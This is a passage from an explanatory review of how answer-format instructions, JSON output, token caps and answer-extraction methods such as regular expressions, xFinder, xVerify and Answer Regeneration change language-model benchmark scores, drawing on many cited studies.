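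A prompt that asked for the box reduced the format share only to 79%. But the format share was only about 2% in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained in another way. The original 32B model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked, and the trained one rarely did so without being asked. With only one pair, it's unclear whether size, training method or the original model made the difference.

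Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which extractors to use with which exams, so the 82% is not an estimate of how much any published result is inflated. The study does show how researchers can check a published result without repeating the training, by scoring the saved replies again with a second extractor.

### When format explains only part of a gap

A strict scorer can also exaggerate a real difference. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared base models, which have had no chat training, with chat versions of the same models on 400 trivia questions. Both kinds of model received five example questions with short answers, but the prompt for the chat models also included the instruction to "only give the answer in a few words".

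Exact match, the strictest scoring method in the study, gave credit only if the whole reply matched a reference answer, apart from capitalization. People also graded every reply and ignored harmless extra words.

| Model | Exact match, base | Exact match, chat | Human grading, base | Human grading, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 63.75% | 36.25% | 83.75% | 72.25% |
| Llama-2 13B | 56.00% | 0.25% | 72.75% | 56.50% |
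| Mistral 7B | 59.50% | 20.25% | 71.75% | 60.75% |

Exact match accepted one of the 400 replies from the Llama-2 13B chat model, while human graders accepted 226. For Llama-2 70B, the base model led the chat model by 27.5 points under exact match and by 11.5 under human grading. Extra words and other differences in form therefore account for more than half of the exact-match lead, but the chat model still gave fewer right answers.

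Thakur and colleagues classified the errors of the base and chat versions of Llama-2 70B by hand to find the cause of the remaining gap. The two models gave unparseable or entirely wrong replies about equally often. The chat model more often named a plausible but incorrect person or thing. When asked for the first cricketer to score 10,000 runs in test matches, the base model correctly named Sunil Gavaskar, while the chat model named Sachin Tendulkar.

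The paper suggests that chat training made the model lose some of its knowledge. That would fit the errors, but only the chat models were told to be brief, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt.

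## What obeying the instruction costs in accuracy

An answer-only instruction can lower a score even when the extractor identifies every answer correctly, because a model that follows the instruction may skip the written reasoning that would have led it to the right answer.

In a GSM8K problem cited in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours each week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and the model must calculate her pay for a 45-hour week. GPT-3.5 got the right answer, $460, when it wrote out its steps in ordinary text, but failed when it had to use a structured format.

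The calculation has five steps: 45 − 40 = 5 overtime hours, 10 × 1.2 = 12 dollars an hour, 40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, and 400 + 60 = 460. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers immediately, it has to do all five steps in the computation for one or two tokens. Writing the steps out gives it more computation with every token and lets it read its earlier results, so once it has written 400 and 60, only one addition is left.

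The planet question needs much less of this. A model that has learned which planet has the shortest year can name it immediately, without working through intermediate results. Writing an explanation might still help it recall a useful fact.

### Which subjects lose the most

In *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, Renze and Guven (2024) compared the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under three prompts, using 100 multiple-choice questions from each of ten exams. In the first prompt, they asked for only the answer, in the form `Answer("B")`. In the second, they told the model to think step by step before answering, and in the third they added "Be concise" to that instruction. Each prompt included one solved example.

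GPT-4 was significantly more accurate with either kind of written reasoning than with the answer-only prompt on the two mathematics exams, AQUA-RAT and SAT Math. Written reasoning made little difference on the other eight exams, which covered science, medicine, common sense, English, logic and three parts of the US law school admission test. With only 100 questions per exam, a gain of a few points would have been hard to detect. GPT-4 also had little room to improve, because its median accuracy per question was already 100%.

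Asking for concise reasoning roughly halved the length of replies without significantly reducing overall accuracy. But on the mathematics exams, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 27.69% lower with concise reasoning than with full reasoning, while GPT-4's did not fall significantly. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, seems to have needed the longer calculations.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across a much larger set of 1,218 comparisons between written reasoning and direct answers, collected from 110 papers.

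| Kind of task | Average gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points |

"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by almost nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. The researchers adapted their answer-extraction code to each model and dataset and checked that direct answers came early in the replies, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the pattern.

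On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning step by step before answering came from questions where either the question or the reply contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, but the result suggests that the accuracy lost to an answer-only instruction depends heavily on how much calculation an exam contains. A model could lose accuracy on algebra questions and still show no loss on a history exam.

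Sprague and colleagues then tested which part of the work benefits from writing. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then either answer immediately, work through the plan in writing, or run it with other software. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain over a direct answer. Working through the plan helped more, and running it with software usually helped most. For Eliza's pay, this would mean the model can often set up the right calculation but makes mistakes when it has to carry it out without writing.

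Partial reasoning also helps, but only if the model has enough tokens to finish. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 open models with strict token caps. When a reply came within 25 tokens of the cap, the test software inserted "Time's Up!" and a request for the final answer. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 36.2% with a cap of 50 tokens, 56.3% with 150 and 95.9% with 4,096.

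Those figures are for a prompt with an instruction to reason step by step. With an instruction to answer quickly and then check its work, the model scored 57.6% under a 50-token cap and 88.8% under a 150-token cap. So answering early worked better than starting a calculation that the cap interrupted. Researchers who combine a small token cap with a request for reasoning may get lower scores than if they had asked only for the answer.

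### Three requests that look alike

Researchers who want a short, readable answer don't necessarily want the model to skip its reasoning. The table shows three requests they might make about Eliza's pay.

| Request | Reasoning before the answer | Visible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | None | 460 |
| Reason, then answer in a fixed form | Written in the reply | The steps, then "ANSWER: 460" |
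| Reason privately and show only the answer | Hidden from the reader | 460 |

A prompt can restrict the model's answer without suppressing its reasoning, unless it asks the model to answer immediately. The prompts in INCLUDE-2.0 and *ABCD* let the model reason first and restricted only how it gave its final answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version, in which the model reasons freely until it writes a particular token and then has to follow a set format. Letting the model reason first makes its reply longer, however, which gives the researcher's extractor more places to find the wrong answer.

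A reasoning model can obey the instruction by working through every step in its hidden reasoning and then writing only "460", but a chat model with no hidden reasoning has to answer immediately to give the same reply.

"Write the answer only" therefore tests different things in different versions of a model. The score measures which questions the model can answer in one step if it has no hidden reasoning, and what it can work out if it does. If a developer adds hidden reasoning to a new version, its mathematics score may rise sharply even if its immediate answers are no better than before. A score can also fall even if immediate answers are no worse, as when GPT-4's June 2023 version gave terse replies to prompts that asked for steps. A comparison between versions needs to state whether hidden reasoning was on.

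Hidden reasoning still uses tokens. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 95.5% on GSM8K with a cap of 4,096 tokens but 36.2% with a cap of 50, the same as Qwen2.5-32B. If a cap covers both the hidden reasoning and the visible reply, setting it to 16 tokens because the answer is one letter would remove nearly all the reasoning.

### Newer models told to give only the answer

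There is little direct evidence of how much accuracy recent models lose when they answer immediately. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) provides one apparent example. It tested nine open models on the same MMLU-Pro questions with ten different prompts, and the prompt that began "You must reply with only a single letter" produced unusually low scores for every model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 54.8% with that prompt and at least 63.6% with each of the others. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 69.5% with it and at least 70.5% with each of the others.

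But the same prompt also told the models to conclude with "The best answer is" and a letter, and the extractor looked for that phrase. A model that obeyed the opening words and replied with just "F" would have got no credit. The low scores could come from lost reasoning, unparsed replies or both. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop "a curious phenomenon" and leave this prompt out of the rest of their analysis.

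*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) includes a test of newer models on 100 problems from MATH-Hard, the hardest level of the MATH dataset. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for JSON containing only the answer.

| Model | Step by step | Answer-only JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% |
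| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% |

GPT-4o lost 39 points. When Fan added a single reasoning field to the JSON, the model's score went back up to 58.7%, so the JSON format did not cause the drop.

The other three models lost little or no accuracy. They may have solved the problems without writing any steps, or they may have ignored the instruction and written the steps outside the JSON. The second explanation seems likely for GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and generally weaker than GPT-4o and so probably couldn't solve three times as many competition problems without writing anything down. If the Claude models also wrote out steps, their scores don't show how much accuracy a model loses by obeying the instruction. The length of the replies would show whether they did.

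Fan's results on MMLU-Pro questions in law, physics and philosophy give a clearer sign that a recent model can do without visible steps on some subjects. Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.3% with the step-by-step prompt, the highest of the four models. On the questions that both Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 got right, Sonnet's median reply was 4 tokens long, compared with 392 for Haiku. Sonnet apparently answered many of these questions immediately, despite the instruction to reason.

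### JSON and the order of the fields

Researchers often ask for JSON because programs can read it easily. A JSON reply can include reasoning, so in principle the format should not reduce accuracy. Tam and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary text with three structured formats (JSON, XML and YAML) on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. To limit extraction errors, they used a language model to find the answers in the replies. The table shows their GSM8K results for four of the models when the prompt specified the JSON fields.

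| Model | Ordinary text | JSON | JSON replies with parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.07% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.75% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability and that parsing errors are not the main cause of the lower scores. This fits GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, but not Claude 3 Haiku, which lost 63. If all of Claude's replies with parsing errors scored zero and the rest were as accurate as its ordinary text, it would have scored about 35%, so parsing errors alone could explain about 52 of the points it lost. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude scored 87.0%.

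The losses were often larger in JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce valid JSON. One task, Last Letter, asks the model to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% on it with ordinary text and 1.8% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the model was in effect answering immediately.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash also answered before reasoning, because Google's software sorted the JSON fields alphabetically and put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo renamed the answer field "solution", so that it came after "reasoning", and also improved the prompts. The GSM8K score with enforced JSON was then 93.0%, compared with 47.8% in the original study and 93.7% for ordinary text in Castillo's own test. A larger gap remained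 on Shuffled Objects, where the model has to track a series of swaps: ordinary text scored 97.2% and enforced JSON 86.2%.

Answering in JSON sometimes raised scores on classification tasks. On DDXPlus, where a model chooses among 49 diseases, Gemini scored 41.6% with ordinary text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one. Such a task may need little calculation, so restricting the reply would reduce accuracy less.

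The main published objection is Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, which makes software for enforcing formats, and so has a commercial interest in the result. But several of the criticisms are easy to check. The prompts for JSON and ordinary text were different, which makes it hard to attribute a lower score to the format. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

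Kurt also questioned whether the language model that extracted the answers was the "perfect" parser Tam and colleagues call it. On one saved set of Llama 3 8B's replies to Last Letter, a strict regular expression gave a score of 35%, the language model 57%, and looser patterns 61%. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after seeing where the strict one failed, so they had an advantage on these replies. Still, the language model was clearly an imperfect parser, and the choice of extraction method had a large effect on the score.

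Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Enforcing a structure raised the score from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. These gains are too small to show that structure improves reasoning, since four points on Last Letter is only about six of 150 answers. But the rerun does show that much of the original loss was avoidable. Kurt's JSON format for Last Letter had a reasoning field before the answer, so this result doesn't apply to a request for an immediate answer.

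### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes of the accuracy loss. A prompt that asks for JSON may distract the model, and software that enforces JSON may block tokens the model would otherwise produce. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic questions. They used a language model to grade the mathematics answers so that correct answers in unusual notation would not be marked wrong.

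In the six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, exam and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed one even when the researchers only asked for the format. Better software for enforcing formats would therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

The average scores of three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points when the models were asked for a format. The older GPT-5-nano's score fell by 5.2 points. For the open models, answering freely and then reformatting the answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, as did hidden reasoning.

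In a separate writing test, however, asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores of five models by about 10 points on average, whether or not the models used hidden reasoning. An exam answer is easier to separate from its format than a piece of writing is, because the model can work out "460" before it writes any JSON.

Results can also vary for a single model. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks and, using ordinary measures, found a mix of gains, losses and no change. According to Fan, the paper's causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 cases.

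### Does the cost depend on spare capacity?

Fan proposes that the loss of accuracy depends on how close a model is to the limit of its ability. On this account, writing valid JSON takes up capacity that a strong model can spare on an easy problem but a weaker model needs on a hard one. Fan tested four models on five benchmarks. The 1,774-character JSON prompt asked for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. A control prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose.

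JSON changed the scores by no more than 4 points on GSM8K, where every model was already at least 90% accurate, but the differences were much larger on MATH-Hard. The scores below are averages of three runs, separate from those in the answer-only test.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
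| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |

The prose control shows that the longer instructions explain only part of the loss. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points with detailed prose and another 19 with JSON. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, models that did better on the other hard benchmarks tended to lose less from JSON (correlation 0.50). This supports the spare-capacity idea but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate with step-by-step reasoning, yet one lost less than a point with JSON and the other lost 36.

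Most of Haiku's loss came from the token cap. Haiku needed a median of 665 tokens to solve the same problems that Sonnet solved with 94, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit the cap of 2,048. When Fan raised the cap to 8,192, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its step-by-step score. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Haiku did slightly better with a shorter JSON format that had one reasoning field than with step-by-step reasoning.

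Fan reports no parsing failures, but when the extractor couldn't parse the JSON, it took the last number in the text. In a cut-off reply, that number could come from an unfinished calculation.

The GPT-4o-mini results are better evidence for Fan's theory. None of the model's replies hit the cap, and a cap four times as large raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. It scored 37.4% when it reasoned and wrote the JSON at once, 56.7% when Fan told it to reason freely before writing the JSON, and 59.6% with step-by-step reasoning alone. Its lowest score, 10%, came when the API forced it to put its answer directly into a function call, a structured message meant for other software. Those replies contained no separate reasoning, so this was close to a request for an immediate answer.

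Fan also argues that even the strongest models lose accuracy. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems. With hidden reasoning on, the difference was three problems. The model also lost 4 points on GPQA. Neither the AIME loss nor the GPQA loss was statistically significant by itself. The combined loss was significant, but not after Fan included a third exam on which JSON made almost no difference.

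One of Sonnet's results did not replicate, which is a larger problem for the theory. Sonnet scored 93% with the longest JSON format in the original tests. When Fan repeated that test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores with step-by-step reasoning and shorter formats stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the company's API and keeps the original figure. If the later scores are right, a long JSON format can lower a strong model's score by about 30 points on problems it can otherwise solve, and the contrast between Sonnet and the weaker models largely disappears.

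## Extracting answers with a second model call

When written reasoning makes an answer hard for a regular expression to find, researchers can send the reply to a language model, which returns the answer in a form that a program can mark. The second call adds some cost, and the second model can make its own mistakes, the most serious of which is to produce its own answer to the exam question instead of extracting the one in the reply.

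### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a chat model answers the planet question with "Venus takes 225 days and Mercury only 88, so I'd go with Mercury." The right option is B. The table shows what each method would send to the second model and what that model should return.

| Method | Input to the second model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| General model as extractor | Question, options and reply, with an instruction to return the chosen letter or "none" | B |
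| xFinder | Question, reply, type of answer and list of allowed answers | B |
| xVerify | Question, reply and reference answer | Correct |
| Answer Regeneration | Original prompt and reply, followed by "Answer:" | B |
| Answer matching | Question without options, reply and reference answer | Match |

The first method needs only a chat model and a prompt. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a set of science texts for training models, includes a typical prompt. The extractor's instructions are to look for statements such as "The answer is B" and to use the final answer if the reply contains a correction. The extractor briefly explains what in the reply indicates the answer, then gives a letter or "NO_ANSWER". A program compares the letter with the answer key, as it would after using a regular expression.

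xFinder is a family of small models that does only this job. To build it, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, collected replies from more than ten models and labeled the answer that each reply gave. GPT-4 labeled the training replies twice with different prompts, and people relabeled those on which the two rounds disagreed, along with all the mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned 19 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,900 examples. An xFinder model returns one of the allowed answers or "[No valid answer]".

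xVerify, from an overlapping team, combines extraction and marking. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained it to decide whether a whole reply is equivalent to the reference answer, so it can accept "one hundred" for 100 or "alpha" for α. Its output is only a verdict of correct or incorrect. A researcher who disagrees with the verdict can't see which answer the model took from the reply.

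Answer Regeneration, which Jo and colleagues proposed alongside their comparison of extraction rules, normally uses the tested model for both calls. The model first reasons and answers as usual. The software then sends back the original prompt and the whole reply, adds "Answer:" and turns reasoning off. For a multiple-choice question, it picks the option that the model now gives the highest probability. Some option always has the highest probability, so the software records an answer for every reply, even one that never reached a conclusion.

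In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) change the exam as well as the marking. They remove the options, let the model answer freely and use a second model to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. This method, called answer matching, works for "Which planet has the shortest year?" but not for "Which statement is NOT correct?", which makes no sense without its options.

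### Trained models against regular expressions

Yu and colleagues tested xFinder on 4,482 hand-labeled replies to exams that were not in its training data. For questions with lettered options, the table compares xFinder with GPT-4 and with the regular expressions used by three public programs for running exams.

| Method | Same answer as people | Same right-or-wrong verdict as people |
|---|---|---|
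| UltraEval | 59.5% | 78.4% |
| lm-evaluation-harness | 65.9% | 81.2% |
| OpenCompass | 77.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 90.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 97.5% |

The verdicts are more accurate than the extracted answers because some extraction errors don't affect the score. If a reply gives C and the key is B, the verdict is still right when the extractor finds no answer. GPT-4 produced the verdicts using a separate prompt that included the reference answer.

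The regular expressions did better on an earlier test set, whose prompts asked models to end with "The answer is". On that set, lm-evaluation-harness extracted 85.0% of the lettered answers correctly, and the smaller xFinder extracted 97.4%. The exams also differed, but Yu and colleagues attribute the change to the prompts. An extraction rule can also fail almost completely on one exam. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 80.3% and 77.0% with two of the programs, 2.2% with UltraEval, and 80.2% with xFinder.

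The smaller xFinder is also cheap. It processed 800 replies for about 2 cents, whereas GPT-4 cost about $5.

xVerify's results are similar. On multiple-choice replies from exams outside its training data, the version with 0.5 billion parameters gave the right verdict 96.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% for GPT-4o and 71.4% for OpenCompass.

In both cases, the developers built the test as well as the model, and the test replies resemble the training replies in many ways. Other researchers have had worse results. When Jo and colleagues used xVerify to mark answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it gave four of their five models a score of 0.0%. Simple text matching on the regenerated answers gave the same four models between 47% and 56%. A score of exactly zero is more likely to come from a fault in the setup, or from replies very unlike the training data, than from ordinary misjudgment.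 Either way, a researcher who had not looked at the replies would have reported badly wrong scores.

General models can fail as badly when they act as judges. With one marking prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 3.1% on TriviaQA when it judged its own answers and 93.9% when a DeepSeek model built on Llama judged them. *VerifyBench* (2025) compared specialized and general judges across several subjects and found that specialized models were more accurate overall but struggled with varied answers. General models recognized more of the right answers but were less precise.

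### Agreement with human readers

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful independent test of xFinder in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They gave three multiple-choice exams to eight open chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four prompts. The first left the reply format open. The second asked for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter. The third asked for only that final line, which is close to an answer-only instruction. The fourth had no format instruction but included five solved examples.

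Four people then read 1,000 of the replies to MMLU-Redux, 250 from each prompt, and recorded the letter that each reply gave or "[No valid answer]". They did not know the right answers or which model had written a reply. A reader who knows that the answer is B may be quicker to find a B in a confused reply.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If p is the share of replies on which two readers agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

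κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The table shows the values multiplied by 100.

| Compared with human readers | Open form | Reasoning, then answer | Answer line only | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
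| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the models were told to give only the answer line, the trained extractors had almost no advantage over regular expressions. When the models reasoned first, the extractors were about 5 or 6 points ahead of regular expressions but still about 7 points below the human readers. A second model therefore helps most with replies that include reasoning, although it is also least accurate on them.

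The readers marked 29 of the 250 replies with reasoning as having no valid answer, compared with 5 of the 250 with only the answer line. Of the 58 such replies across all four prompts, 23 gave conflicting answers, 15 reached the 512-token limit and 12 did not pick any of the options. The rest refused to answer or attached the wrong letter to an option's text.

### Free reasoning or a fixed format

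Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off between making answers easy to extract and letting models reason freely. Whether reasoning appears to raise the eight models' average score on MMLU-Redux depends on the extractor.

| Prompt | Regular expressions | xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Answer line only | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Asking for reasoning appears to add nothing to scores when regular expressions extract the answers, but it adds 2.4 points when xFinder does. The contrast is sharper for individual models. When the prompt asked for reasoning, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 43.1% to 37.7% with regular expressions but rose from 43.3% to 43.7% with xFinder. A researcher using only regular expressions would have concluded that reasoning made this model worse.

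In science and mathematics, the average xFinder score was 2.5 points higher with free-text answers than when the prompt asked for only the answer line. Over the whole exam, the difference was 1.7 points. Scores in the humanities hardly changed, which fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning mostly helps with calculation.

Molfese and colleagues suggest that the true scores with free text may be higher because the extractors are imperfect, but their own findings suggest the measured scores are too high. When xFinder disagreed with the human readers, it had usually returned a letter for a reply that they considered invalid. Such a letter can only raise the score. Picking a random letter for every invalid reply would have added about 2.9 points with the reasoning prompt and 0.5 with the answer line. This 2.4-point difference is as large as the whole gain from reasoning. xFinder probably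 didn't do this for every invalid reply, but a gain this small can't be trusted without checking those replies.

### Replies that contradict themselves

xFinder repeatedly made errors on two kinds of reply. In the first, the reasoning supports one option but the conclusion names another. For example, one model correctly explained that most prehistoric Venus figurines come from Europe, then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". In the second, the reply endorses several options. One model, asked which of four statements about a function was true, called each one the correct answer in turn.

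Molfese and colleagues built a test set, MMLU-Adversarial, with 1,000 examples of each of two kinds. For the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed the final answer in real replies but left the reasoning unchanged. For the second, it wrote arguments for more than one option. The researchers then checked the examples by hand. An extractor passes if it returns "[No valid answer]".

| Extractor | Reasoning contradicts the answer | Several answers |
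|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The first column partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as the answer. A teacher marking the reply about figurines might well take "B. Africa" as the answer and mark it wrong. xFinder's developers defined the answer as what comes after the reasoning, so returning B is right by their definition. The second column is more damaging, since a reply that endorses every option hasn't chosen one. Later developers have paid more attention to such cases. *CompassVerifier* (2025), for example, also tests whether its model can recognize invalid replies.

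### Reading the answer or solving the question

If an extractor returns a letter for a reply that contains no answer, it may have guessed or worked out the answer from the question, which it normally receives along with the reply. The score then reflects the extractor's knowledge as well as the tested model's.

In January 2024, Khatun and Brown tried ChatGPT as an alternative to their extraction script. At first, they presented the exam question and the tested model's reply as earlier messages in a chat and asked ChatGPT to extract the answer from the previous response. ChatGPT sometimes answered the exam question instead. They got better results by quoting the question and the reply as a conversation between a user and another chatbot, and by telling ChatGPT to respond with "None" if the reply gave no letter.

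Even with those changes, ChatGPT was right on only 66% of the hand-checked replies, against 95% for the script. The script found no answer in 728 of these replies and was wrong about only 7 of them. ChatGPT got 234 of the same 728 wrong, so it returned something other than "None" for at least 227 replies that contained no answer. That is nearly a third of the replies with no answer, although the prompt allowed "None".

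A model fine-tuned for extraction can still return a letter when the reply doesn't choose one. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder artificial replies that listed all the options and said that one was correct and easy to identify, without naming it. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder model returned a letter for 58.9% of these replies, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. The smaller model returned a letter for 45.7% of the replies, and 29.3% of those letters were correct.

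The larger model clearly solved many of the questions, while the smaller one did little better than guessing. The researchers conclude that xFinder generally tries to solve the question, but on this exam the evidence supports this only for the larger model. When given a simpler artificial reply, "The correct option is:" followed by every option, the smaller model returned a letter 96.9% of the time and was right on 23.1%.

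Suppose that 10% of a model's replies to four-option questions contain no answer, and the extractor returns a letter for all of them. Random letters would add 2.5 points to the score, while an extractor that solves 70% of the questions would add 7. A more capable extractor may read replies better, but it also gives more undeserved credit when it solves the questions itself.

A judge model that has the reference answer can still rely on its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers in question-answering tests with different ones and checked whether judges followed the replacements. They often didn't, and their accuracy fell. Nearly all of that loss disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own knowledge. This suggests that the judges could follow the procedure but tended to favor their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.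 That does little harm on questions the judge can answer reliably, but it is a bigger risk on specialized exams, where the key may be right and the judge wrong.

### Asking the tested model to finish its answer

Answer Regeneration raised the MMLU scores of all five reasoning models that Jo and colleagues tested, even compared with the best extraction rule for each model. Some replies hit the token cap before the reasoning ended. The last column shows the most these replies could have added to the score, assuming the second call got them all right.

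| Model | Best rule | Answer Regeneration | Gain | Most from unfinished replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, Llama 8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 | 5.1 |

At least 3.2 points of Qwen3-32B's gain must have come from replies with complete reasoning, where the rule had presumably missed or misread the answer. For the other four models, unfinished replies could in principle account for the whole gain. The second call is unlikely to have got all the unfinished replies right, but the researchers report a clear improvement on them. In these cases the model is using the second call to finish its work rather than just repeat an answer.

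With this method, the Qwen3 models' scores also rose with model size. On GSM8K, it beat the best rule for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which scored 91.1% with this method and 91.9% with the best rule.

Jo and colleagues hand-checked 300 MMLU replies on which the rule and the second call disagreed. The second call's answer matched the human reading far more often than the rule's did. However, the published comparison leaves out replies that gave no definite answer or several letters, which are the ones where the second call is most likely to return an answer the reply didn't give. The check therefore shows only that the second call works well when a reply contains one definite answer. In a similar check on GSM8K, the second call's answer was correct in 16.3% of the disagreements and the rule's in 6.1%. In more than three-quarters of them, neither answer was correct.

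Tests with a much weaker model in the second call give better evidence that this call mostly extracts answers already in the first reply. When Llama 3.2 1B extracted the answers from Qwen3-32B's replies to MMLU, the score was 86.5%. With Gemma 3 1B it was 86.9%, and both are almost the same as the 87.1% from Qwen3-32B itself. Llama 3.2 1B could not have solved that many questions, since it scored below 50% on MMLU-Redux with every prompt that Molfese and colleagues tried.

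A stronger second model may add some of its own knowledge to the answers it extracts. Replies from the DeepSeek model built on Llama scored 68.8% when that model also made the second call, 67.5% when Gemma 3 1B made it, and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. The higher score with Qwen3-8B may only reflect better extraction from confused replies, but Qwen3-8B also has more knowledge than the model under test, and the scores can't separate the two effects.

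Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both calls, because they consider giving the final answer to be part of the exam. This keeps another model's knowledge out of the score, but it also gives the tested model a second turn, which researchers should disclose when they compare the score with one from a single reply. If the second call is only meant to extract the answer from the first reply, a weak model is safer than a strong one, provided that it reads accurately.

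### Dropping the options

Answer matching doesn't require letters, so a model can't lose credit for writing "Mercury" instead of "B". Chandak and colleagues had a different reason for removing the options, which give away some of the answers. They fine-tuned a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where they put chance at 10%.

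They compared marking methods using Scott's π, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa. On hard mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it compared answers with the reference. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference but only 0.72 without it. It is much easier to check whether an answer means the same as a reference than to check whether it is right without one.

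People marked 800 replies from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, by comparing them with the reference answers. When recent large models were also given the reference answers, they agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did, and Qwen3-4B came close. Large models did worse without the reference answers, and the strongest ones made more than 80% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

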